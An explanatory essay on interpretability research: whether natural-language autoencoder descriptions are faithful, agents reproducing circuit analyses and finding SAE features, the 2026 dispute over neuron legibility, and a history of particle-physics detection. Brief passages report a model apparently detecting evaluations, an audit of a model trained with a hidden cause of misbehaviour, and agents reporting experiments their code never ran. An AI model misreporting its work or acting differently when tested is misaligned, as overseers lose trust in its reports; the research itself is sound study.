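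*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner that is strong evidence against treating an NLA's good reconstruction as proof that its description is true. They gave one NLA implausible descriptions at the start of training and another the usual summaries. The two ended with nearly equal FVEs, 0.68 and 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of the first one's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that reconstruction shows only which activation a description refers to. Similarly, a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its plot.

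*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked individual claims in NLA descriptions against the text that produced the activation. For four NLAs that Anthropic released, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA's description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, for instance if they describe what the model predicts will come next.

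The descriptions were still informative enough for a language model that saw nothing else to answer questions about the text's topic, tense and similar properties with 79% to 86% accuracy. To rule out answers based on the general subject, Lek and colleagues compared each description with that of a closely related text, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" instead of "Alice lent Bob a book". The correct description made the right answer more likely, and this advantage grew early in training. But the share of unsupported claims rose as the reconstructions improved, whereas Anthropic had found it roughly flat in its own models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that with long training, descriptions became less useful for identifying a text's historical period even as reconstruction kept improving.

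Anthropic's researchers suggest trusting broad themes over details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens over those that appear once. They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a hungry animal, the NLA's description included "rabbit" before the model had written the word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

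That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number but hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, though the edit did not favour any particular number. This is better evidence that the description had captured a cause of the behaviour. However, the effect depended on sampling settings, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

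When nobody can observe a belief directly, researchers can check whether the readings change when the belief should. Based on NLA descriptions, Opus 4.6 seemed to suspect it was being tested in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 actual evaluations and tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

Studies disagree on whether such tools help an agent. In the audit of the Haiku model, agents with an NLA could find the hidden cause without searching the training data, while SAEs brought no reliable benefit. The researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which helps NLAs, but they applied the same rules to every run. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave agents a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked them to predict whether the change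 would alter the model's behaviour. Oracles, NLAs and SAEs all failed to improve their predictions. This may be because these models, unlike the Haiku model, had no trained secret, so the transcript already contained most of the useful information.

### Comparing agents with published research

An agent that can do a researcher's work should be able to reproduce published findings. Haklay and colleagues tested whether agents could do this for six circuit analyses from earlier papers. In one, the original researchers had studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and had sorted 18 of its attention heads into six groups by function.

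The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and 20 prompts. It could see which tokens a head attends to and what the model would predict from an intermediate layer. It could also replace a component's output with the same component's output on another prompt. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

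The agent often came close to the published analyses but did not consistently match them. A simpler system, in which Claude received one fixed set of results and could not run experiments, did about as well. The agent's own experiments may have added little, or the comparison may have failed to detect what they added. Haklay and colleagues identify three pitfalls that make it hard to tell which.

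**The published answer may be wrong or incomplete.** An earlier paper described one attention head as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent graded against the paper's description would lose marks for correctly reporting this.

The agent tested its ideas on new sentences, for example by replacing the people with a company and a client. The simpler system could not do this, but it received the same credit whenever it reached the same answer, because the evaluation scored only the conclusion.

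The model may be able to give the answer without doing the analysis. When asked directly, Claude listed the heads in the "Mary and John" circuit and their functions without running any experiments, though during the analysis it never mentioned that it recognized the task. For another circuit, it guessed much of the mechanism from the prompts.

The researchers tested how much the systems relied on memory by mixing shuffled results into the experimental results. Accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. The drop shows that memory alone cannot explain the performance, but with less shuffling the systems may have been either remembering the answer or recovering the pattern from the unshuffled results.

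Their proposed alternative requires no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers swap the weights that decide where a head attends and, separately, those that decide what it passes on. The average change in the model's predictions is the distance between the two heads. A silhouette score then compares each head's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

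silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. On five of the tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groups scored 0.02 to 0.21, and the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07. On four of these tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' groupings.

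This test avoids memorized answers, but it checks only how an agent groups the heads. Two heads could be perfectly interchangeable even if the agent described both incorrectly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instead uses a benchmark built on InterpBench, a collection of models whose circuits are known from their construction.

### A benchmark for finding features

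*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten agents on a narrower kind of task. In each task, the agent received a concept, such as Portuguese, tax filings or clinical symptoms, and had to find which of the 131,072 features in one layer of a Gemma model best represented it. The agents wrote their own test texts and saw the resulting activations. Each agent attempted all 20 tasks three times.

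The researchers compared each chosen feature with a reference feature that experts had selected. Rank measures how prominent the chosen feature is among all features on texts about the concept, and a score of 100 means it ties with the reference. Selectivity measures how well the feature's activations separate those texts from similar ones. To measure steering, the researchers added the feature's direction to the model's activations and measured how much more the output expressed the concept.

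| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The agents nearly matched the experts on selectivity but reached only about half the experts' steering score. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents are weak at finding features that cause behaviour. The study's design probably contributed to the gap, since the agents could measure activations but could not try steering before submitting an answer. Some of the reference features also came from a public list of features for steering.

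The reference was not always the best choice either. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a feature with perfect selectivity and a steering score of 88.8, above the reference's 85.0. The feature's overall score was only 64 because it was weakly active, with an average rank about 49 times as far down the list as the reference's.

Other errors were clearly the agents' own, as they could design a good experiment and still misread the result. Claude Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a "Portuguese" feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 found that its feature for clinical symptoms had an activation of 70 on a medical history without symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible. Opus 5 did read another test correctly, rejecting a promising "cat" feature after finding that it responded to "copycat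 killer" and "catalytic converter".

### What researchers gain and lose

The clearest measured gain from using agents is more testing. The circuit agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each component it analysed. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent took about three minutes and cost about 0.6 cents per feature, so analysing an SAE with 262,144 features would cost about $1,600. But more testing did not reliably improve results. In the feature benchmark, Kimi K3 came first after writing 39 texts and testing 32 features per task on average, while Gemini 3.8 Flash came sixth with 83 texts and 67 features.

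An agent can also read raw examples without the fatigue that gave Nick Cammarata afterimages of curves. It is still conjecture that this leads agents to notice more than people do, because none of these studies gave both the same examples and counted what each noticed. The misread activations also show that an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

Researchers have measured one case in which agents' assumptions hurt their performance. In the audit of the Haiku model, agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the first stage, which contained the invented Oxford study. The agents seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from later training, and mainly searched the later data when they had access to it.

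An AI analyst may also share the blind spots of the model it studies. An NLA starts as a copy of that model, so it may be unable to describe something the model itself cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a secret trigger for bad behaviour as a possible example, but call the concern speculative. The circuit study found that Claude and GPT-5, the judge, had both memorised the same published circuit. This shows that even models from different companies can share knowledge that affects a result, but it isn't evidence that they share blind spots. Researchers could test for shared blind spots by planting known features in a model and checking whether analysts from the same model family miss more of them than other analysts do.

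Agents also produce reports faster than people can check them. Chenhao Tan says the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting agents' work, not running the experiments. In some of the projects Tan's group examined, the agent reported disabling components to test their effect, but its code contained no such test. The group gives examples of this but not how often it happens. It is building a second agent to check whether the code follows the plan, whether the results can be reproduced and whether the findings hold in new cases, but the group does not yet know how to evaluate that agent.

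These studies did not track what researchers read before and after they began using agents, so it is also conjecture that researchers who delegate this work will lose their feel for the raw data. InterpAgent logs every prompt, score and intervention, so its users can still go back to the activations behind an explanation.

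## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be understood

An agent that explains neurons one at a time is useful only if a short description can capture what a neuron does. For most of the early 2020s, two striking examples from an image model and two very low scores from language models led researchers to believe this was rarely possible. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped produce much of this evidence, said that he and his colleagues had misread it.

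### The evidence for tangled neurons

Both examples came from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. One was the neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers call 4e:55 after its position in the network. The other was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 and published in *Zoom In* the next year. In this circuit, a feature for cars seemed to spread over a set of neurons that detected dogs. They concluded that the network stored the car feature as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

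If networks store features this way, knowing that a neuron responds to cats would not help researchers predict that it also responds to cars, and they would need a tool like an SAE before they could study the network at all.

Two measurements from 2023 suggested that language models were just as tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the person who rated neurons in Anthropic's small one-layer model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI's automated project, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these were the 5,203 neurons, out of about 307,000, for which GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance in activations (a correlation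 above about 0.71).

A neuron can score low even if it responds to a simple pattern. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or described it correctly and then simulated the activations badly. The human rater could also have missed patterns. Still, human inspection and automated scoring gave the same discouraging result on different models, and many researchers turned to SAEs.

### A new reading of the two examples

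Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October 2026 and called it a working hypothesis. He argues that neurons are mostly legible as they are and that both early examples were errors.

He now thinks that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat activate the neuron. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

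The report attributes the original mistake to feature visualization. ImageNet contains so many pictures of cats and dogs that the synthesized images tended to include whiskers and fur. People who saw these details took the neuron for an animal detector. For the new interpretation, Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what suppresses the neuron most strongly, which the earlier work had neglected.

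The V shape explains more than "cats and cars" does, since it also covers flames and fireboats. But it is a loose description, and someone looking for something that foxes, flames and cars have in common will probably find it, as the annotators in the BERT study usually did even for random directions. The method from the curve study would give stronger evidence. If the neuron detects V shapes, a V drawn in plain lines should activate it without any cat or car, and the activation should fall as the point becomes rounder.

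In the new account, the dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. 雷峰网 reports that the team used AI agents to trace the circuit and disable parts of it. A car seen from the front therefore activates these neurons just as a dog looking into the lens does, and they send signals to circuits for both cars and dogs. Visualizations had shown only dogs because the training pictures included far more dogs than cars.

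Cammarata also makes an argument that does not depend on how anyone interprets the images. If the network represented the car in a combination of neurons, a later part of the network would have to use that combination, and he says that nothing does. He had never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of nobody who has published one. Until then, researchers had treated this one example much like a golden event in physics.

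### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, rather than superposition, to explain why one neuron responds to several things. In this account, a neuron develops new responses from earlier ones during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, but each step follows from the one before.

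The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find. They began responding to things related to what they already responded to, rather than to arbitrary ones.

Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will put unrelated features into the same neuron, whereas recursive generalization predicts that each neuron will cover a broader concept. For example, one car neuron would replace several for particular kinds of car.

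Cammarata tested this by training versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. He reports that they were broadly legible at every size, and that smaller versions had broader neurons. At the original size and with the original training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the old network. He concludes that faults in the old architecture had made its later layers messy, and that weak tools had made them look worse.

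In a more extreme test that 雷峰网 describes, he cut layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing the ten detectors for separate orientations.

These results are good evidence that a network with a shortage of neurons can still have neurons that make sense. They are weaker evidence that the network stores nothing in combinations of neurons, because ten neurons that each make sense could still carry extra information in the pattern of their activations. One test would be to see whether a detector could recover a curve's exact orientation from the ten activations together. If it could, the small layer would hold more information than the ten descriptions cover.

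雷峰网 goes further, suggesting that the features SAEs find may be artefacts of the method, partly because some responded more broadly than the original neurons. They cannot all be artefacts, since the Arabic-script feature in Anthropic's small model matched a property a computer can check.

### What the 90% estimate counts

The essay's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata reports that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though many of these also have minor, related responses. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

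*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A neuron affects later layers by adding a fixed pattern of numbers multiplied by its activation, so a positive activation adds the pattern and a negative one subtracts it. Researchers describe the two poles separately because they have opposite effects and may occur on quite different texts.

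Counting poles gives a more favourable figure than counting whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Many of these neurons would still respond to a different thing at each pole.

The result also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it activates on 1,000 passages, with a maximum activation of 10. The activation is above 5 on 100 passages about the *Titanic*, between 2 and 5 on 300 about other voyages, and below 2 on 600 about steam engines.

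| Activations counted | Passages | What the passages are about |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the maximum | 100 | The *Titanic* |
| At least a fifth of the maximum | 400 | Mostly other voyages |
| The strongest 50% | 500 | Voyages, the *Titanic* and some steam engines |
| All | 1,000 | Mostly steam engines |

The same neuron can have one, two or three functions, depending on the counting rule. Cammarata says that weak activations usually add related things and seldom make a neuron incomprehensible. He would rather accept each neuron's natural range than apply one threshold to all. That may fit the neurons better, but it relies more on the auditor's judgement and makes the total harder for others to reproduce.

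Auditors must also decide what counts as one job. They could treat closely related idioms in two languages as one job or as two. The "diy" neuron has one job if its history counts, but a rater who saw only a page of examples could reasonably say that it has several. Cammarata examined some sets more closely and found that about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He warns that these samples were small. Not being an arbitrary mixture is also an easier standard to meet than having one main job.

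He did not want a headline figure and had removed the number from a draft, but early reviewers felt "unanchored" without it. He asks readers to treat any single cleanliness score as a rough guide rather than something to optimize, and thinks it is more important to know why things share a neuron.

### What the critics said

The 26,000-word essay spread quickly. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon called it an important moment in the history of science. It also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

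Several researchers objected. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their responses:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the post was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier.
- Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that researchers understand at less than 0.01%, and thought that the post would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field.
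- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

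Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A person could know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to explain how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

Legible neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a network either. Each layer of a language model usually has several times as many neurons as there are numbers in the state it passes on, so the patterns that neurons add to this state must overlap, even if every neuron has a single function.

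### Tests on language models

Potts's criticism of the October essay was fair, since the essay's figures for language models were preliminary. Less than four weeks later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical study of another Qwen model. Cammarata co-wrote it, so it is not an independent replication.

The model they studied is a mixture of experts. Each layer has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations affect the model's predictions this little, an auditor has a reason to ignore them that the October estimate lacked, besides avoiding awkward cases.

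They also sorted each neuron's activations by role, based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than it sounds, as with "French text" on equal groups. If a neuron activated on 1% of ordinary passages, and the judge correctly classified 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't, only 16% of the passages the judge picked out would activate the neuron.

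A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

An outside test of the sparsity result was less encouraging. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one minute per description, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to read the descriptions of all the neurons the largest model needs for one token.

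The figure for Goodfire's own model also excluded one expert that is active on every token, which the researchers had not touched. When inneratom-ai included this expert, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose from about 8% to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or to 12% when all the neurons were ranked together.

The most useful independent evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In a companion study, they used neurons to steer models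 about as well as trained methods did, and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

Earlier work had supported the same view. In November 2025, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce showed that small circuits built from neurons can reproduce what the model does.

None of these studies repeats the 90% estimate. The published figures differ in the network, the unit and the standard:

| Estimate | Network | Standard | Result |
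|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One-layer language model | A person's rating of a neuron, out of 14 | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | An explanation captures over half of a neuron's variance | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Retrained InceptionV1, last layer | A neuron is easily interpretable | 99–100% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | A pole has one main job | About 90% |

It is therefore largely unclear how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% is due to better tools, how much to newer models and how much to a more lenient standard. Finding out would require applying one standard to both old and new models.

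The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the descriptions need to work in unseen situations, since unexpected behaviour is most likely there. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The apparent meaning of BERT's neuron 221 changed with the collection of texts, which is a good reason to run such tests.

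### Errors by eye and by score

Cammarata's audit also contained a scoring error. The tool reported that the *Titanic* neuron had unrelated functions, but inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation. For example, in "you've missed the boat", such a neuron could activate on "the", before any mention of a ship.

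Shone and Dunlap found a similar case in a Llama model. One neuron adds the word "John" in response to both prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, from a collection that Choi and colleagues at Transluce produced in 2024, covers what activates the neuron but does not mention "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output serves a single function.

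A fault like this affects every neuron that anticipates a word, so it can shift the total for a whole model. The misreading of 4e:55 concerned one neuron and caused harm because researchers generalized from it. But the tool's fault was easier to correct, because someone could add the missing information and run the tool again, which isn't possible with the impression that a page of cat faces made in 2020.

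Rechecking only suspicious cases can introduce a new bias. Suppose a tool audits 1,000 poles, wrongly calling 50 of them tangled and another 50 clean. Researchers who inspect only the poles it calls tangled will find the first 50 mistakes and miss the other 50. Correcting only the first 50 raises the measured share of clean poles by five percentage points and makes it less accurate, because the two kinds of mistake had cancelled out. An audit also needs to recheck a random sample of the poles the tool called clean.

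inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test the 90% claim. It would be most convincing if the labelers worked with a threshold fixed in advance and did not know which examples came from neurons and which from random directions.

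## How particle physics moved from reading photographs to counting events

Anyone who audits neurons must choose between studying a few closely and counting many roughly. Particle physicists argued over a similar choice for most of the twentieth century. *Abbild und Logik*, a German translation of parts of historian of science Peter Galison's 1997 book *Image and Logic*, divides their instruments into two traditions. The image tradition makes pictures of single events, and the logic tradition counts large numbers of them.

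### What each tradition records

Instruments of the image tradition make the path of a charged particle visible as a trail of droplets in the damp gas of a cloud chamber, dark grains in a photographic emulsion, or a string of bubbles in the overheated liquid of a bubble chamber. The ideal proof was a golden event, a single picture so clear that nobody needed further data. Each picture shows every charged particle that crossed the chamber, including any that nobody expected. People look through the pictures later and set most of them aside.

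In the logic tradition, the basic instrument is a counter. A Geiger counter gives a pulse of current when a charged particle passes through it, but it does not show the particle's path. Galison's example is a type of experiment from the 1930s, with one counter above a bar of gold and another below. A particle that gets through the gold sets off both counters almost at once. Two unrelated particles will sometimes do the same, so a single coincidence does not prove that one particle crossed the gold. Physicists therefore calculate how many coincidences to expect by chance and look for an excess.

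Suppose each counter clicks 100 times a second at random, and the circuit treats two clicks as simultaneous if they come within a millionth of a second of each other:

chance coincidences per second = 2 × 100 × 100 × 0.000001 = 0.02

That makes 72 an hour, with a typical random fluctuation of √72, or about 8.5. If the physicists record 100 coincidences in an hour, the excess of 28 is about 3.3 times the fluctuation. After ten hours at the same rate, the excess is 280, more than ten times the fluctuation, which is now about 27. The effect is then beyond reasonable doubt, though nobody can tell which of the 1,000 coincidences were real. The circuit counted only paired clicks and did not record what any of the particles did.

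Spark chambers, in which sparks jump between metal plates along a particle's path, also belong to the logic tradition. Many produced photographs, but counters triggered each one.

Galison links each tradition to a different kind of reliability. A bubble chamber mainly protects against missed discoveries, because it records everything that leaves a track, while a counter experiment mainly protects against false ones, because physicists can select the events they want, change the apparatus and run it again. Image physicists suspected that the circuits discarded something essential before anyone could see it. Logic physicists replied that "anything can happen once", a phrase also quoted in *Galison's Image and Logic, Part 1*, an episode of the podcast Oddly Influenced about the book.

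Few physicists switched between reading photographs and counting events. Galison cites a count of 3,480 pairs of successive publications on one branch of particle physics. In 94% of the pairs, both papers used the same kind of instrument. Frederick Reines, who helped discover the neutrino with counters, had 316 publications by 1995, only one of which belonged to the image tradition. In *What can particle physicists count on?*, a symposium on the book, Galison (1999) attributes this continuity to training, shared techniques and a shared sense of what makes a good argument.

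### The positron photograph

In 1932, Carl Anderson photographed a track in a cloud chamber divided by a lead plate six millimetres thick. A magnetic field bent positive and negative particles in opposite directions, but a negative particle moving down leaves the same curve as a positive one moving up, so Anderson needed to know the direction of travel to determine the charge. He could tell the direction from the plate, because a particle loses energy in lead and the field then bends it more sharply. The track curved more sharply above the plate, so the particle had been moving up and its charge was positive. It could not have been a proton, because a proton with that curvature would have stopped much sooner. Anderson had photographed a positron, the positive counterpart of the electron.

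This golden event was persuasive because the plate ruled out the obvious alternative. Without the plate, a photograph of the same particle would have been much weaker evidence.

Other photographs needed more support. Luis Alvarez, who led the bubble-chamber group at Berkeley, describes one case in his Nobel lecture, *Recent Developments in Particle Physics* (Alvarez, 1969). In 1947, George Rochester and Clifford Butler photographed two V-shaped tracks and correctly concluded that they had found new unstable particles, but they then ran their chamber for two years without seeing another. Physicists became confident only after Anderson's group took a cloud chamber up a mountain in 1950 and found about one such track a day.

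The historian Jeff Hughes, in the symposium with Galison, also objects to treating such photographs as self-evident. In the search that produced Patrick Blackett's famous 1924 pictures of nitrogen nuclei breaking up, only eight of about 400,000 tracks showed the effect. People had selected and presented those eight as part of a larger research programme, and other laboratories got results that were less clear or even contradictory.

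### Counting antiprotons

The discovery of the antiproton, the proton's negatively charged counterpart, was a success for counters. In 1955, Owen Chamberlain, Emilio Segrè and their colleagues at Berkeley produced antiprotons by firing protons into copper. According to Oddly Influenced, each antiproton came with about 62,000 pions, lighter particles of the same charge. If the counters had mistaken just one pion in 10,000 for an antiproton, they would have recorded about six false antiprotons for every real one. Someone using a detector to find one deceptive conversation among thousands has the same problem.

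The team distinguished antiprotons from pions by their speed, since a heavy particle moves more slowly than a light one with the same momentum. A pion took about 40 billionths of a second to travel between two of the counters, and an antiproton took about 51. The team wired five counters of two kinds in sequence, so that a particle had to pass several tests of its speed. If two tests each independently let through one pion in 1,000, together they would let through one in a million, or about one false antiproton for every 16 real ones.

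The team had enough evidence from the counters to announce the discovery. Clear pictures soon followed in photographic emulsions. Galison notes that these came from another subgroup of the same collaboration, so they were not an outside replication. But emulsions have none of the timing circuits that could have misled the first subgroup, and both methods were unlikely to produce the same false particle.

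### From film to histogram

Cloud chambers produced a few interesting events a day, and a physicist with a projector and a slide rule could keep up. After Donald Glaser invented the bubble chamber in the early 1950s, the rate rose about a hundredfold, according to the introduction to physicist Paul Hough's lecture *A Computer Learns To See* (1962). A typical experiment needed about 100,000 exposures to obtain a few tens or hundreds of events with strange particles, the family that includes Rochester and Butler's discoveries.

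By the end of 1965, three bubble chambers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, were producing more than 300,000 photographs a week. Looking at each one for a minute would have taken 125 people working full-time. CERN's *Bubble chamber photo from 1961* records that one of the laboratory's chambers took more than 40 million photographs in 12 years, on 20,000 kilometres of film. Galison (1992) writes in *Fortran, physics, and human nature* that bubble chambers "buried physicists".

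The laboratories divided the work into steps:

1. **Scan.** A scanner projected each photograph onto a table and looked for patterns on a list, such as a V that seemed to start from nothing.
2. **Select.** The scanner noted the number of each picture with an interesting event and passed it on. Most pictures went no further.
3. **Measure.** An operator at a measuring machine recorded the positions of points along each track.
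4. **Reconstruct.** A computer combined views from different angles into tracks in three dimensions and calculated each particle's momentum. It then tried out different identities for the particles and checked whether energy and momentum balanced.
5. **Plot.** Another program sorted thousands of events into histograms, in which a new short-lived particle could appear as a bump.

Measuring was slow because it had to be very precise. In a magnetic field of B tesla, a particle with momentum p follows a circle with a radius of R metres, and a piece of track L metres long departs from a straight line by a distance s:

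p = 0.3 × B × R

s ≈ L² / 8R

Here p is in GeV/c, the usual unit of momentum in particle physics. The field in Berkeley's largest chamber was 1.5 tesla. A particle with a momentum of 5 GeV/c would follow a circle with a radius of 11 metres, and 30 centimetres of its track would depart from a straight line by one millimetre. An error of a tenth of a millimetre in measuring that departure would change the calculated momentum by about 10%.

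Most scanners were women, often the wives of graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, according to Oddly Influenced. By the 1960s, running experiments on a large chamber involved about a hundred people, including physicists, engineers, programmers and scanners.

Reconstructing events had also been slow. Before Alvarez's group wrote a program for it, an experienced physicist could solve only a few cases a day, balancing energy and momentum by moving points around on a plot of a sphere. One visitor was upset that so many people were writing software while measured events piled up. Even after the program was written, a physicist still had to choose when several sets of particle identities fitted an event.

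Physicists also judged the histograms by eye, and Alvarez did not trust them to do it well. A program called GAME generated 100 artificial histograms from a smooth curve with no real bumps. The group hid the real histogram among them and asked physicists which bumps looked significant. In the first trial, the experimenter did not know that his own histogram was in the pile, and he picked two of the artificial ones and dismissed the real one. In effect, the artificial histograms were a null baseline for human judgement.

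### What scanners noticed and overlooked

In 1956, Berkeley had no professional scanners yet, and the physicists found the film so absorbing that they took turns at the viewers. They kept records only of strange particles, but Alvarez and two colleagues kept noticing what looked like a negative pion coming to rest in liquid hydrogen and decaying into a muon, another light particle. Earlier work had shown that a pion could not do this. The muon tracks were all about the same length and often began after a gap of some millimetres.

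The first particle was also a muon. It had pulled a nucleus of ordinary hydrogen and one of heavy hydrogen so close together that they fused, and the energy released had ejected it. Nobody had been looking for this fusion, and a program that searched only for strange particles would have skipped all these pictures.

The physicists, too, had overlooked many examples, because they assumed that the tracks on either side of a gap belonged to unrelated particles. Alvarez adds that the discovery depended on a poor beam. The beam was supposed to contain only K mesons, a kind of strange particle, but it was full of pions and muons, and a better filter would have removed the particles that led to the discovery.

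### Alvarez, Kowarski and the role of people

Physicists disagreed about how much of this work to give to machines. In the same symposium, the philosopher William McKinney draws on Galison's book to describe Alvarez as convinced that people had to remain central because they recognise patterns so well. Lew Kowarski, who headed CERN's Data Handling Division, was an early supporter of automation.

Alvarez invented a machine to suit this view. *The Scanning and Measuring Projector* (Munson, 1963) describes a table onto which an operator projected the film. After finding an event, the operator slid an opening about six millimetres wide roughly along each track. The machine measured the exact positions of the bubbles visible through the opening, and a computer checked them at once, so the operator could correct a mistake while the picture was still on the table. Munson contrasts this with proposed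 systems that would "eliminate the human operator".

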